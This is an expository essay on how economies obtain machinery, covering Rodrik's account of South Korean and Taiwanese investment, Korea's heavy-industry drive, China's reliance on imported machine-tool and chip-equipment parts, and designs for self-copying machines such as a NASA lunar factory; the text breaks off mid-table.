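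Suppose instead that the economy makes those machines itself at 29% above the import price. This is the real extra cost that Mundle and Mukhopadhyay's comparison implies for Indian machines. Growth then falls from 10% to 8.8%, and the doubling time lengthens by less than a year. South Korea and Taiwan therefore gained more from avoiding a delay than from avoiding the higher price. An economy that makes its own machines has to build a machine industry before it can invest 30% of its output, whereas one with enough foreign exchange can order the machines at once.

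### Rodrik's argument that investment came first

Most economists in the early 1990s explained the success of South Korea and Taiwan by their exports. In that account, governments removed the bias against selling abroad, exports became very profitable, and the profits paid for investment. Rodrik (1995), in *Getting interventions right*, argued that this account reverses cause and effect.

He first uses prices to argue that better incentives did not cause the export boom, since exporting did not become much more profitable when the boom began. In South Korea, export incentives in 1964–65, including subsidies, were at most 10% better than in the previous couple of years and worse than in 1959–60. By the mid-1970s exports' share of output was nearly ten times its early-1960s level, yet exporting was relatively less profitable. Taiwan's first export spurt, in 1963–64, coincided with a rise of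 about 10% in the real value of its currency, which made exporting less attractive.

A better return on exports does not reliably increase investment either. In Turkey the profitability of exporting rose by more than half in the early 1980s, but private investment fell. In Chile exporting became more profitable after 1982, but private investment responded sluggishly until 1989. Rodrik adds that South Korea's exports were too small at first to drive growth across the whole economy, since by one estimate they accounted for no more than 10% of its growth in 1966–70.

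His own account starts with a rise in the profits firms could expect from investing. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 raises its investment from 10 to 20, and half of the increase goes to machines it cannot make. Its imports rise by 5. If foreigners will not lend the money, its exports must also rise by 5. The goods are available because households finance the investment by saving 10 more and buying 10 less. Firms export 5 units of the cloth and shoes that households no longer buy, and the labour that made the other 5 can move into construction, so the price of exports need not change much.

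He set this out formally in *Trade Strategy, Investment, and Exports* (1995). The data broadly fit his account. In both countries, imports and investment rose together as shares of output until the end of the 1970s, and equipment accounted for most of the rise in imports.

### Which came first?

The timing in the mid-1960s fits less well. Victor Norman, a Norwegian economist who commented on the paper, compared Rodrik's own series for South Korea and found that exports took off before machinery imports did.

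| Year | Exports, share of output | Imports of capital goods, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | about 2% | 2–4% |
| 1965 | 6% | 2–4% |
| 1966 | about 7% | 2–4% |
| 1967 | about 7% | about 7% |

He found the same order of events in Taiwan. South Korean firms can hardly have expanded their exports in 1964 to pay for machines that they would not order until 1967. One possible reply is that the new exports replaced American aid in paying for imports the country already needed. This would balance the accounts, but exports would then have risen for a reason other than the demand for machines, which is Norman's point.

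The last row also shows that South Korea's exports did not pay for all its imports. In 1967 its imports of capital goods alone were about as large as all its exports, and it still had to pay for food, fuel and raw materials. Loans and aid filled the gap. Rodrik calls the inflow of money from abroad moderate but manageable in South Korea and small in Taiwan. Loans let South Korea buy machines before its exports could pay for them, and it could service those loans because its exports kept growing.

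Norman preferred Adam Smith's much older explanation that the size of the market limits the division of labour. A small country that wants efficient factories therefore has to sell abroad. South Korean shipyards had a quarter of the world market by the mid-1990s, and Hyundai alone built a tenth of the world's new tonnage. South Korea's home market was too small to support such yards. On this view, growth could not have gone far without exports, though exports did not cause it.

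Gene Grossman, the other commentator, agreed that exports had not been the main cause of growth but doubted that governments had been essential either. He cited calculations by the economist Robert Barro that compare the two countries with the average country. The largest contribution to their growth came from low initial incomes combined with good schooling and health, which added 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points a year. High investment rates added less than one percentage point a year. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, which Rodrik also cites, that capital accumulation explains most of the growth and rising efficiency explains little of it. Part of the disagreement may arise because investment is especially profitable in a well-schooled country with few machines, so calculations like Barro's can attribute to schooling some growth that took place through investment.

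Both sides agree that the rise in exports mattered to the investment boom, and Rodrik himself thought the boom would probably not have happened without it. For an economy that needs foreign machines, this matters more than which came first, because South Korea could not have kept investing 30% of its output with export earnings of only 2% of output.

### What the two countries could not import

Rodrik also had to explain why investment became profitable in the early 1960s and not before. He argued that some inputs are hard to import. A modern factory needs skilled mechanics, suppliers who can make parts to its specifications, and know-how that blueprints don't fully record. Producing any of these on a small scale is expensive. Investors won't set up a specialist supplier without customers or build a factory without suppliers. An economy can therefore be stuck in what economists call a coordination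 failure, even though all the investors would profit if they invested together.

Hyundai could buy the designs and equipment for its first ships, but it could not reliably build them until it had trained its own people. It bought its design from a Scottish firm that built ships in two halves because the firm's yard could hold only half a ship at a time. Hyundai did the same, and the halves did not fit. Japanese firms would sell it engines, though apparently at a higher price than Japanese yards paid. Customers also asked for design changes that Hyundai could not make without its own designers.

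Governments in both countries helped break the deadlock. South Korea nationalized its banks after the 1961 military coup and lent to favoured firms at interest rates often below inflation. President Park Chung-hee let investors know that the state would rescue them if approved projects failed. When tanker orders collapsed in 1975, he required Korean refineries to ship their oil in Korean-owned tankers, which created customers for Hyundai's shipyard. India's machine builders had no similar buyer to fall back on after 1965.

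Taiwan relied more on tax relief and state companies. Public enterprises made 28 to 38% of the country's investment from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, and many supplied materials to private factories. When four private firms were making the plastic PVC from an imported chemical, the government required them to join state companies in a venture that used a cheaper domestic chemical.

Rodrik admits that his evidence for a coordination failure is circumstantial. He notes that the Philippines and Sri Lanka had about as much schooling relative to their income in 1960 and grew far more slowly. Norman replied that shipbuilding is a poor example of an industry that others depend on, because its customers are shipping lines and its yards still imported steel and main engines. This criticism weakens the theory more than it weakens the account of the yard. Even if few Korean industries depended on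 ships, Hyundai's experience shows that making machines requires some skills that a country has to produce at home, however open its trade.

### The heavy and chemical industry drive

In 1969 President Richard Nixon told America's Asian allies that they would have to provide for their own defence, and in 1971 the United States withdrew a third of its ground troops from South Korea. North Korea had spent the 1960s building an arms industry, and the South had none. South Korea's early attempts to make weapons failed because the steel and components were not good enough. In January 1973 Park's government launched a drive to build six industries: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

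Foreign lenders had already refused to finance smaller versions of the plan. The World Bank declined to finance an integrated steel mill in 1969 because South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. The planners thought investment could create one. They studied what Japan had done at the same stage and borrowed parts of its long-range plan for 1958–68.

The drive had three main tools:

- State-directed loans, which made up half of domestic credit and cost about 5 percentage points less than ordinary loans.
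- Tax relief, such as a choice between a five-year tax holiday, a credit for buying machinery and faster write-offs.
- Exemption from import duties, of up to 100%, for firms in the chosen industries.

The exemption is the biggest difference from India. Lane (2025) found in *Manufacturing Revolutions* that firms in the targeted industries faced much lower duties on imported inputs than other firms did, and that tariffs on competing imports did not rise much to protect them. An Indian lathe builder paid heavy taxes on steel and bearings and could pass the cost on to customers who had no alternative. South Korea was trying to make more of its machines and their inputs at home while still importing whatever its new industries could not yet make.

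The steel company POSCO came to rely less on imports as Korean firms learned to supply equipment and spare parts. The domestic content of its output rose from 44% in 1977 to 75% in 1984. The state had built POSCO without World Bank money and provided its port, roads, railway and power station. The Bank later judged POSCO to be arguably the most efficient steelmaker in the world.

### What Lane measured

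One successful steel mill is not enough to show that the drive worked, because the same government also backed projects that failed. Lane assembled yearly records for every manufacturing industry from 1967 to 1986 and compared the industries named in the drive's laws with the rest. He measured the gap between the two groups each year relative to 1972, the last year before the drive. Any gap that opens after 1973 is an effect of the policy if the two groups would otherwise have grown in parallel, as they had between 1967 and 1972.

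He ran the comparison on two sets of data. One divides manufacturing into 278 narrow industries but starts only in 1970. The other has 88 broader industries and starts in 1967. These are the average differences after 1972, relative to industries outside the drive:

| Outcome | Narrow industries | Broad industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Investment | +81% | +25% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% |
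| Value added per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The investment and employment estimates for broad industries are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the direction is the same throughout. The gap did not close when the drive ended after Park's assassination in 1979. The other industries also kept growing, so the targeted ones did not simply take their capital and workers.

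Most of the extra output came from extra resources. Employment and investment rose far more than output per worker, and in 1980–86 targeted factories produced between 0 and 6% more than others from the same inputs. The targeted industries did become better exporters. For their products, the chance that South Korea would export more than a typical country's share rose by about 11 percentage points. Much of this gain came in the 1980s, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed it.

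The lenders' refusals suggest that the planners did not just pick industries that were about to take off anyway, because the lenders were informed outsiders with money at stake and had predicted the opposite. Lane also compared the same industries in other countries and found that South Korea's chance of becoming a strong exporter in them was 11 to 13 percentage points higher than that of countries at a similar level of development.

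The drive also helped the industries that bought its products. Among industries outside the drive, those that got one percentage point more of their inputs from targeted industries had about 4.4% higher value added and about 0.5% lower prices after 1973. The price result is weaker, because those prices had already begun to fall in relative terms before the drive. The buyers' exports also improved, mostly in the 1980s. A planner in the tradition of Fel'dman and Mahalanobis would hope for these gains, since the purpose of making steel and machines is to supply other industries.

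Firms that sold to the targeted industries gained little or nothing. Lane suggests this was because the chosen industries were already near the start of the chain of production and had few domestic suppliers. Duty-free imports may be another reason, because a Korean machine works that needed special steel or bearings could order them from Japan.

The study does not count what the drive cost. The economist Ian Little calculated that the yearly return on investment in South Korea fell from 31% in 1963–73 to 18% in 1974–79, and he blamed the drive. The first oil shock, which came in the same years, must explain some of the fall. But if the drive caused even half of it, the country gave up a good deal of output in the 1970s for industries that paid off in the 1980s. Lane's comparison between industries can show that the policy built the ones it aimed at, but not whether the whole economy grew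 faster as a result.

### Taiwan's cheap lathes

Taiwan entered machine-building without a comparable drive. Its machine-tool makers were mostly small private firms, many of them around the city of Taichung. They built ordinary lathes and milling machines to well-known Japanese and American designs and bought castings and parts from neighbouring workshops. The state contributed mainly indirectly, by letting firms in several industries, including machinery, import plant equipment duty-free from 1965.

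The Taiwanese machines were less accurate than Japanese ones and much cheaper. In a 1977 article on the industry, the economist Alice Amsden amended Adam Smith by arguing that the division of labour depends on the type of market as well as its size. Repair shops in Taiwan and Southeast Asia did not need the precision that aircraft factories pay for, so a firm that could not compete for aircraft factories' orders could still make a living selling to repair shops. India's HMT had built ever more complex machines for a protected home market and had suffered when Indian investment stalled, whereas Taiwanese firms could look for buyers abroad.

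From the late 1970s, buyers increasingly wanted computer-controlled machine tools. Building a controller, which reads a program and moves the cutting tool accordingly, requires electronics and software that a small lathe builder does not have. Taiwanese firms bought their controllers, mainly from the Japanese company Fanuc, and kept making the mechanical parts themselves.

That choice made economic sense because the cost of designing a controller is fixed, so it adds less to the price of each unit when more are sold. Suppose the design costs $20 million. A firm that expects to fit the controller to 2,500 lathes must add $8,000 to the price of each, while a specialist that sells 100,000 controllers adds $200. If a bought controller accounts for a quarter of a lathe's price, the builder has only 75% closure by value, but it keeps three-quarters of its export revenue and can expand as fast as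 demand allows. A lathe made entirely in Taiwan would have had full closure but would probably have attracted few buyers.

A country that chooses this route gives up making the most advanced part of the machine, along with any say over who else gets that part. By the mid-1980s, Taiwan was selling so many machine tools in the United States that the US government pressed it to limit those sales.

### A few countries make the machines

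South Korea and Taiwan invested unusually fast, but it was common for countries to import their equipment. Eaton and Kortum, in *Trade in capital goods*, found that a handful of advanced countries do most of the world's research and also export most of its capital goods. Caselli and Wilson (2003), in *Importing Technology*, confirmed the pattern across nine types of equipment, from computers to vehicles. The pattern was strong enough that they used a country's imports of each type as a stand-in for its total investment in that type. Mutreja later calculated that seven countries accounted for 78% of the equipment production in her sample.

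Mutreja also compared how much capital countries have per unit of output. Rich countries have about six times as much equipment as poor ones by this measure, but for buildings the ratio between countries near the top and near the bottom is only 1.7. Any country can put up a building with local materials and labour, but poor countries lack the equipment they have to buy from abroad.

Trade barriers make equipment more expensive for countries that import it. Eaton and Kortum attribute about a quarter of the differences in productivity between countries to differences in the price of equipment relative to other goods, and about half of that effect to barriers to trade. Their figures come from a model, and lower tariffs would not remove the causes of the other half. Still, the figures suggest that India's high duties on machinery were expensive for an economy trying to invest more.

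Across Mutreja's sample, countries that import a larger share of their equipment tend to be slightly poorer (the correlation is −0.19), so the evidence does not show that importing machines makes a country rich. Most poor countries import their machines, as South Korea did, but they buy far fewer.

### What the strategy needs from the rest of the world

A country can buy better machines than it can make only if another country already makes them. South Korea and Taiwan had a supplier and a guide in neighboring Japan, which was a generation ahead. Rodrik observes that their officials could see their own future by looking at richer countries, and that choosing industries becomes harder once a country has nearly caught up. The supplier also has to be willing to sell. Japanese engine makers had little reason to help a shipyard that competed with Japanese shipyards, and the higher price Hyundai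 faced for engines was an early sign of this problem.

The other condition is that foreign buyers are large compared with the seller. Grossman pointed to work by the economist Jaume Ventura on why small countries can keep investing so heavily. In a closed economy, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. A small trading country can avoid this for a time by moving workers into industries that use more machines, because it can sell the products at world prices. This works until the country is big enough for its own sales to push those prices down.

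That can happen quickly. Suppose a country supplies 1% of the world market for a product, its exports grow by 20% a year and the market grows by 5%. After about 24 years its share reaches 25%, the share South Korea reached in ships. If it starts with 10% of the market, it reaches 25% in about seven years. From then on it can grow only a little faster than its customers unless it finds new products, as South Korea did when it moved from wigs and plywood to ships, steel and electronics.

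India's size makes it difficult to compare with South Korea. In 1960 India had about eighteen times as many people. To buy as many foreign machines per person in the same way, it would have had to sell about eighteen times as much clothing, plywood and footwear, and by the early 1970s rich countries were already restricting imports of such goods from South Korea. India could certainly have exported more than it did, and its planners' pessimism about exports was a poor reason to neglect them. But that pessimism was a better reason to doubt that a country of India's size could import most of its machines.

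## China's machine-tool industry today: how much of the loop a very large economy closes

China makes about 30% of the world's manufactured goods, according to *Made in China 2025* (2026), a report by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). It also makes more than a third of the world's machine tools, and in 2025 it became their largest exporter for the first time. But it imports a fifth of the machine tools it uses, by value, and many of the controllers and precision parts in the ones it builds. Japan imports about the same share of its machine tools, though its home market is a tenth the size, so China's size alone does not explain how much of the loop it has closed.

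### Output and trade

VDW, the German machine-tool builders' association, collects figures from more than 50 countries. Its *Marktbericht 2025* (2026) gives these figures for China, in billions of euros, for complete machines without spare parts or accessories.

| Year | Output | Exports | Imports | Used in China | Imported share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 23.6 | 27% |
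| 2022 | 25.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 26.0 | 24% |
| 2023 | 25.3 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 23.7 | 24% |
| 2024 | 26.6 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 24.1 | 21% |
| 2025 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 23.4 | 20% |

In 2012 China imported €10.6 billion of machine tools, a quarter of the world's machine-tool imports. Its imports have since fallen by more than half.

The export boom is partly a result of weak demand at home. Chinese firms bought no more machine tools in 2025 than in 2024, so builders sold 13% more abroad, with the fastest growth in Southeast Asia and South America. Some of China's exports come from factories that Japanese, German and Swiss companies run in China. The home market has since begun to recover. *机床行业年报&一季报总结* (周 and 钱, 2026), a stockbroker's review of the industry, reports that sales of computer-controlled machine tools in China were 11% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

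A wider Chinese count also includes parts, cutting tools and abrasives. AMT's *International News From the Field* (2026), a bulletin from the American machine-tool association, puts the 2025 totals at $10.3 billion of imports and $23.2 billion of exports. Complete machines made up only $5.4 billion of those imports, close to VDW's figure at that year's exchange rate. A count of machines alone therefore leaves out almost half of what the industry and its customers buy abroad.

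### A large market is not enough

A large home market is not enough to close the loop. In VDW's figures for 2025, the United States does not rank next after China in self-sufficiency, despite the size of its market.

| Country | Home market | Imported share of use | Exported share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | €23.4 billion | 20% | 31% |
| United States | €10.2 billion | 54% | 24% |
| Germany | €4.6 billion | 47% | 75% |
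| Italy | €3.7 billion | 36% | 59% |
| South Korea | €2.5 billion | 33% | 54% |
| Japan | €2.4 billion | 22% | 75% |

A large economy helps because a specialist can spread the cost of a design over more customers, as Japanese controller makers did by selling to Taiwanese lathe builders. But those customers can be abroad. Japanese firms reached a large scale by exporting three-quarters of their output, much of it to China. A Chinese newcomer has the world's largest home market, but it must win customers there from foreign firms that already have high sales volumes and decades of practice.

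The newcomers won the simple products first. Boullenois, Black and Rosen report in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) that China is fully self-sufficient in basic computer-controlled machine tools. The domestically made share of mid-range tools has risen from 62.6% to 73.5%, but Chinese firms hold only about 15% of the high end. Tractors follow the same pattern. By 2019 China made 96% of the tractors it used with up to 100 horsepower, but only 17% of those with 200 or more.

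Estimates of the share of high-end machines made in China depend on how "high-end" is defined. All About Industries, a trade publication, puts the share at about 20% and cites a forecast in Chinese state media of 60% by 2030. A count of all five-axis machines, including small and fairly cheap ones for the electronics industry, gives 55% for 2024. Five-axis machines account for only about a tenth of China's spending on computer-controlled machine tools, so they can make up at most half of the fifth that is imported. The rest includes grinding machines, gear cutters and lasers.

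### Inside a five-axis machining centre

An ordinary milling machine moves its cutter in three directions. A five-axis machining centre can also tilt the cutter or the workpiece about two more axes, and move along all five at once. It can cut a jet-engine blade or a ship's propeller without reclamping the piece, which would add a small error each time.

The numerical controller works out the movements and sends commands to electric motors. Each motor turns a ball screw, a threaded shaft that converts rotation into straight motion, and linear guides keep the moving parts on a straight path. Bearings support the screws and the spindle, the fast-turning shaft that holds the cutter. An error in any of these parts can end up in the finished piece, however good the others are. Heat can also cause errors, because a steel screw one metre long grows by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre for each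 degree it warms.

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme to strengthen Chinese firms in advanced manufacturing, with targets for their share of the home market. Boullenois and her co-authors at the research firm Rhodium Group judged in May 2025 that China had not achieved the targets for high-end machine tools and their parts, taken as a group. They wrote their study for the US Chamber of Commerce, many of whose members compete with Chinese firms. AMT's import figures support their judgment.

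| Part | Target for Chinese firms by 2025 | Latest evidence | Leading foreign makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete high-end machine | 80% | about 15% | DMG Mori, Mazak |
| Numerical controller | 80% of standard types, 30% of "smart" types | imports of $1.05 billion in 2025, up 17% | Fanuc, Mitsubishi Electric, Siemens, Heidenhain |
| Spindle, ball screws, linear guides | 80% of medium and high grades | imports of $1.38 billion in 2025 for all core components, down 1% | NSK, THK, Hiwin, Bosch Rexroth |
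| Cutting tools | none given | imports of $1.27 billion in 2025, up 3% | Sandvik, Kennametal |
| Design software | none for the high end | the leading Chinese firm had under 10% of the market in 2022 | Dassault, Siemens |

There is no comparable figure for machine-tool bearings, but wind turbines offer a parallel. Chinese firms now make many turbine bearings, though turbine builders still buy the most demanding ones from foreign suppliers.

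China's imports of controllers rose by 17% in 2025, while the dollar value of its machine-tool output rose by about 7%. One year doesn't establish a trend, and some buyers may have been building up stocks. But the increase fits a wider pattern that Boullenois and colleagues describe, in which China's move into more advanced products has increased its demand for some specialized imports. A country that stops importing ordinary lathes and starts building five-axis machines may need more foreign controllers.

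Five companies supply about 69% of the world's controllers, according to the *Global Numerical Control System Market Research Report 2026*, a commercial report whose estimates are hard to check. Chinese firms are trying to enter this market. Bork's *Kede CNC Builds the AI Brain for China's Five-Axis Machines* describes a company that makes both five-axis machines and their controllers, and runs an AI model for them on servers from a Chinese chip designer. Bork's *Huazhong CNC Builds Machine Tools with an AI brain* covers a rival in Wuhan whose newest controller is supposed to raise accuracy by 30%. These are promises about new products, and they don't show how many factories would choose a Chinese controller over one from Fanuc.

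**Mechanical parts.** Makers of spindles, screws and guides have to finish them to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, usually on grinding machines. China imported $680 million of grinding machines and $550 million of gear-cutting machines in 2025. Its dependence on foreign parts is therefore partly a dependence on foreign machines. A Chinese firm that wants to make better ball screws may need a foreign grinder, whose own screws must be at least as good as the ones it makes.

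**Software.** Foreign firms supply more than 90% of the software that Chinese industry uses for research and development. Dassault of France and Siemens of Germany together had over half of the Chinese market for computer-aided design in 2022. Software does not wear out, so a factory that lost its supplier could in principle keep using its existing copy. However, many licences now expire, and new machines may need new versions.

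China's imports of machine-tool controllers and core components cost $2.4 billion in 2025, and its factories made about $31 billion of machine tools. If all the imported parts went into new machines, they made up about 8% of the value of that output, which implies about 92% closure by value. Closure could be higher, because factories buy some of the imported parts as spares. It could also be lower, because foreign-owned plants in China make some of the domestic parts, and Chinese parts may contain imported chips or steel.

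The result is within the 90 to 96% range that Freitas and Zachary cited for manufacturing in space. China, with 1.4 billion people, imports much the same kinds of parts as the designers of a small lunar factory expected to import.

### Chip-making equipment: closing the loop under pressure

China's machine-tool builders can still buy most of the foreign parts they want, unlike its chipmakers. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023.

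A chip factory builds a circuit in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, prints a pattern on it with light and etches away what it doesn't need. Each of these steps needs a different kind of machine, and the factory repeats them dozens of times.

TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that Chinese firms made 25% of the chip-making equipment in use in China in 2024 and 35% in 2025, against a target of 30%. The figures come from the Chinese industry's own association. If total demand had stayed the same, Chinese equipment makers would have sold 40% more in one year. Three more years of 40% growth, with demand still unchanged, would bring them close to supplying the whole market.

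But an average like this can rise a long way while one essential machine is missing. Chinese firms have done best in etching and film deposition. In lithography, the step that prints the chip's pattern, the Dutch company ASML was still the only supplier of the most advanced machines in 2025. It also had about 90% of the market for the next most advanced type, which China did not produce either, according to Boullenois and colleagues. A factory with Chinese machines for every other step still cannot make an advanced chip without a lithography machine. The foundry at India's Heavy Engineering Corporation held back two other plants in the same way.

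China also became more dependent on imports while trying to rely on them less. Its imports of chip-making equipment more than tripled between 2015 and 2023, because the new chip factories needed foreign machines. India's machinery imports rose for the same reason after 1956.

The cost has been high, although no single total exists. The central government's chip investment fund has raised about 690 billion yuan (roughly $95 billion) in three rounds since 2014. Much of that went to chip factories, and the figure excludes tax relief and local government spending. Boullenois and her colleagues found that state investment through such funds, across all industries, grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. They also describe "profound waste" from local governments paying for duplicate projects, and note that productivity growth stalled over the decade.

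China's results vary by product. Foreign firms supplied all its memory chips in 2015, but by 2022 Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15%. A 2025 assessment by a South Korean research institute put Chinese firms ahead of Korean ones in some technologies, though other analysts doubt that they can keep up without foreign equipment.

### What a cut-off would do

Dependence on a foreign part can mean at least three things. Domestic firms may be unable to make it, as with ASML's machines. They may be able to make it, but not as well. Or they may make it just as well but at a higher price, so buyers choose the import.

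Trade figures do not separate these cases, but prices help. In an example from scientific instruments, Boullenois and colleagues report that the oscillators China imported in 2020 cost more than 10,000 yuan each, while those it exported cost about 1,800. Buyers who pay that much more are probably looking for quality. In *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom* (Jiang, 2026), engineers at a car-parts factory in Hubei province said that Chinese machines could handle most daily production but that they still bought foreign ones for key jobs, for stability and precision.

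The difference greatly affects growth. The example economy from the first section reinvests 40% of its output and doubles every 8.3 years. Suppose foreigners supply a fifth of its new machines, as they do for machine tools in China, and then stop.

| What home makers can do | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Make equally good machines for 25% more | 7.7% | 9.0 years |
| Make machines that wear out twice as fast | 7.6% | 9.1 years |
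| Make no replacement, but all other machines work without them | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Make no replacement, and every other new machine needs them | −5% | never |

The share of imports is 20% in every row, but the economy is barely affected in the first two rows, while in the last it shrinks until it can make the missing part. The import share is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a dependence is. China's purchases of foreign controllers are small in value, but a five-axis machine cannot run without a controller. China has second-best controllers, which puts it nearer the second row than the fourth.

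Russia has faced something similar since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments restricted sales to it. VDW estimates that Russia's machine-tool output doubled from €0.2 billion in 2021 to €0.4 billion in 2025, and that the imported share of the machine tools it used fell from about 90% to 67%. Russia used about €1.3 billion of machine tools in both years, but its use peaked at €2.1 billion in 2023.

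Russia did not close its loop. It mostly changed suppliers, and about 93% of its imported machine tools now come from China.

### Could Japan and Germany do without imports?

Japan comes closest. It imported only €0.5 billion of machine tools in 2025, and its firms make controllers, spindles, screws, guides and bearings as good as any in the world.

Germany imports almost half of the machine tools it uses, but much of this seems to be by choice, because its factories make every main type. In 2025 they built €640 million of gear-cutting machines, while Germany imported only €20 million. Its largest foreign supplier is Switzerland, and VDW estimates that about a fifth of all its imports come from plants that German companies own abroad. Germany also exports almost twice as many machine-tool parts as it imports. If its neighbours stopped selling to it, German builders could probably fill most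 of the gap, at a higher price and after some delay.

Only 6% of the machine-tool parts that Germany imported in 2025, by value, came directly from China (€52 million of €872 million). But that figure leaves out Chinese materials in parts made elsewhere. Most cutting tools for metal have edges of tungsten carbide, and the motors that move a machine's axes usually contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another. China mines most of the world's tungsten and refines most of its rare earths, and neither Japan nor Germany mines significant amounts of either. In 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for several of these materials.

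Boullenois and colleagues call cases in which the rest of the world relies on China "reverse dependencies". This one is serious for machine tools but not absolute, because builders can use motors without rare-earth magnets, which are larger for the same power, and factories can cut metal with steel tools, which are slower, or ceramic ones, which are more brittle. Stocks and recycling would also help for a while. A long cut-off would therefore resemble the second row of the table more than the last. No country today seems able to reproduce its best machine tools entirely from its own resources.

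Japan and Germany also rely on Chinese customers. China takes 28% of Japan's machine-tool exports, about a fifth of the Japanese industry's output. Germany sold China €1.3 billion of machine tools and parts in 2025, down from a record €2.3 billion in 2018, and German companies made roughly another €1 billion of machines inside China. Japan and Germany together supplied 57% of China's imports, by the wider Chinese count.

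*我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* (陈, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a review of the past ten years, places China at the front of the world's second tier and forecasts that its machine-tool industry will join the advanced group by 2035. *我国高端装备制造产业体系安全研究* (王, 卢 and colleagues, 2026) recommends a supply system that combines backups with flexibility, along with long-term support for the technologies China lacks. Neither paper proposes that China make everything at home at once.

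A backup can be cheap when a second-best part already exists. Imported controllers and core components make up about 8% of the value of a Chinese machine. Suppose Chinese builders bought a third of these parts from home makers who charge 25% more. The average machine would then cost about 0.7% more. If all capital goods rose in price by that much, the doubling time in the example would go from 8.3 years to 8.4. In return, the home makers would get steady orders and practice. This doesn't apply to lithography, where China would first have to develop a machine that only one company in the world has managed to sell.

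## Machines designed to copy themselves: a lunar factory, a printer and a machine shop

Even China imports some parts for its machine tools, but some engineers have tried to design systems far smaller than a national economy that could copy themselves with little outside help. A 1980 NASA study proposed a 100-tonne factory that would copy itself on the Moon in a year of operation. RepRap, a 3D printer first copied in 2008, takes about three days to print its own plastic parts, which make up 48% of its parts, or 13% if nuts and bolts are included. The Autofac, a one-metre automated machine shop that the engineer Carl Feynman proposed in 2024, would copy itself in five weeks from steel and about a kilogram of electronics and other supplies. Neither the Autofac nor the lunar factory has been built.

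### What counts as a copy

John von Neumann, for whom the von Neumann growth rate is named, also worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine follows instructions on a tape to build a second machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. This answers the objection that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

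Von Neumann's machine works in a store of ready-made parts, which leaves out the hard part, making them. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the full report of the NASA study, points out that copying becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. A robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Engineers have built something close to this. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2003 robot that assembled a copy of itself from a few prepared subsystems in 135 seconds.

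A copying time therefore means little without a list of what the machine starts with. Jones and colleagues ask whether a finished circuit board counts as a raw material, or only the copper, glass and resin in it. They settle such cases by what a reasonable person would say. That is sensible for one machine, but designers who define raw materials differently can publish closure figures that are not comparable.

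### The lunar factory

In the NASA design, robots based on front loaders dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates it into elements. Other machines cast and finish parts, and assembly robots put them together. Paving robots melt soil into basalt slabs for the floor, and a roof of solar cells supplies power. The first factory, or "seed", would start as a disc 120 metres across and grow outward.

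The team chose the seed's mass and copying time as trial values. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tonnes was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions and fell within the range of earlier estimates, 15 to 433 tonnes. Some equipment also could not be made much smaller. A plant that leaches metals out of soil with acid must weigh at least a tonne, and the design has two of 1.25 tonnes each.

The engineers then checked whether the machinery could work fast enough. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams, so the seed has about a million parts. The casting robot has to make moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, or about 30 seconds a part. The team thought this feasible because most parts are simple. But the calculation covers only mould-making, and a slower step elsewhere would hold back the whole factory. Freitas and Gilbreath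 also cite an earlier design for a plant that would turn out its own mass in metal products in under six days, which suggests that producing metal is much faster than producing everything else a factory contains.

The factories' growth rate also depends on how they cooperate. If each builds its own copy, their number doubles every working year. If they all work together on one copy at a time, each one starts work sooner and the doubling time falls to about 0.69 years, as the doubling-time formula gives for growth of 100% a year.

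| Working years | Factories, each building its own copy | Factories, all building each copy together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1.8 million |

The first working year goes into setting up the seed. The study allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon's surface is dark half the time. The doubling time is therefore between 1.4 and 2 calendar years. The study also leaves out wear and assumes that factories surrounded by their own copies can still get soil.

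### Closure in elements, energy and information

Energy was the easiest input for the factory to supply itself, because its solar roof would grow with it and the seed needed about 1.7 megawatts. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. Running the factory without people was much harder, but as a fallback, operators on Earth could control the robots while the factory still made its own hardware.

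They calculated matter closure one chemical element at a time:

soil needed per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered).

The amount of soil needed depends on the element that requires the most, because the same soil can yield all the others. Suppose a machine consists of 50% iron, 25% aluminium, 24% silicon and 1% copper. Lunar soil from the dark plains is 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that the plant recovers 93% of every element. The iron then requires 4.1 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machine, and the aluminium and silicon require less. The copper requires 747 kilograms, because it makes up only 14 parts per million of the soil.

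This factory reaches 99% closure by weight with 4.1 kilograms of soil. Closing the last 1% takes about 180 times as much digging, and the true amount is probably higher because the assumed recovery rate is generous for such a scarce element.

The team did the same calculation for three recipes, one based on its own estimate of what the lunar factory would contain and two based on statistics on the materials that the United States consumes.

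| Recipe | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machine, full closure | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
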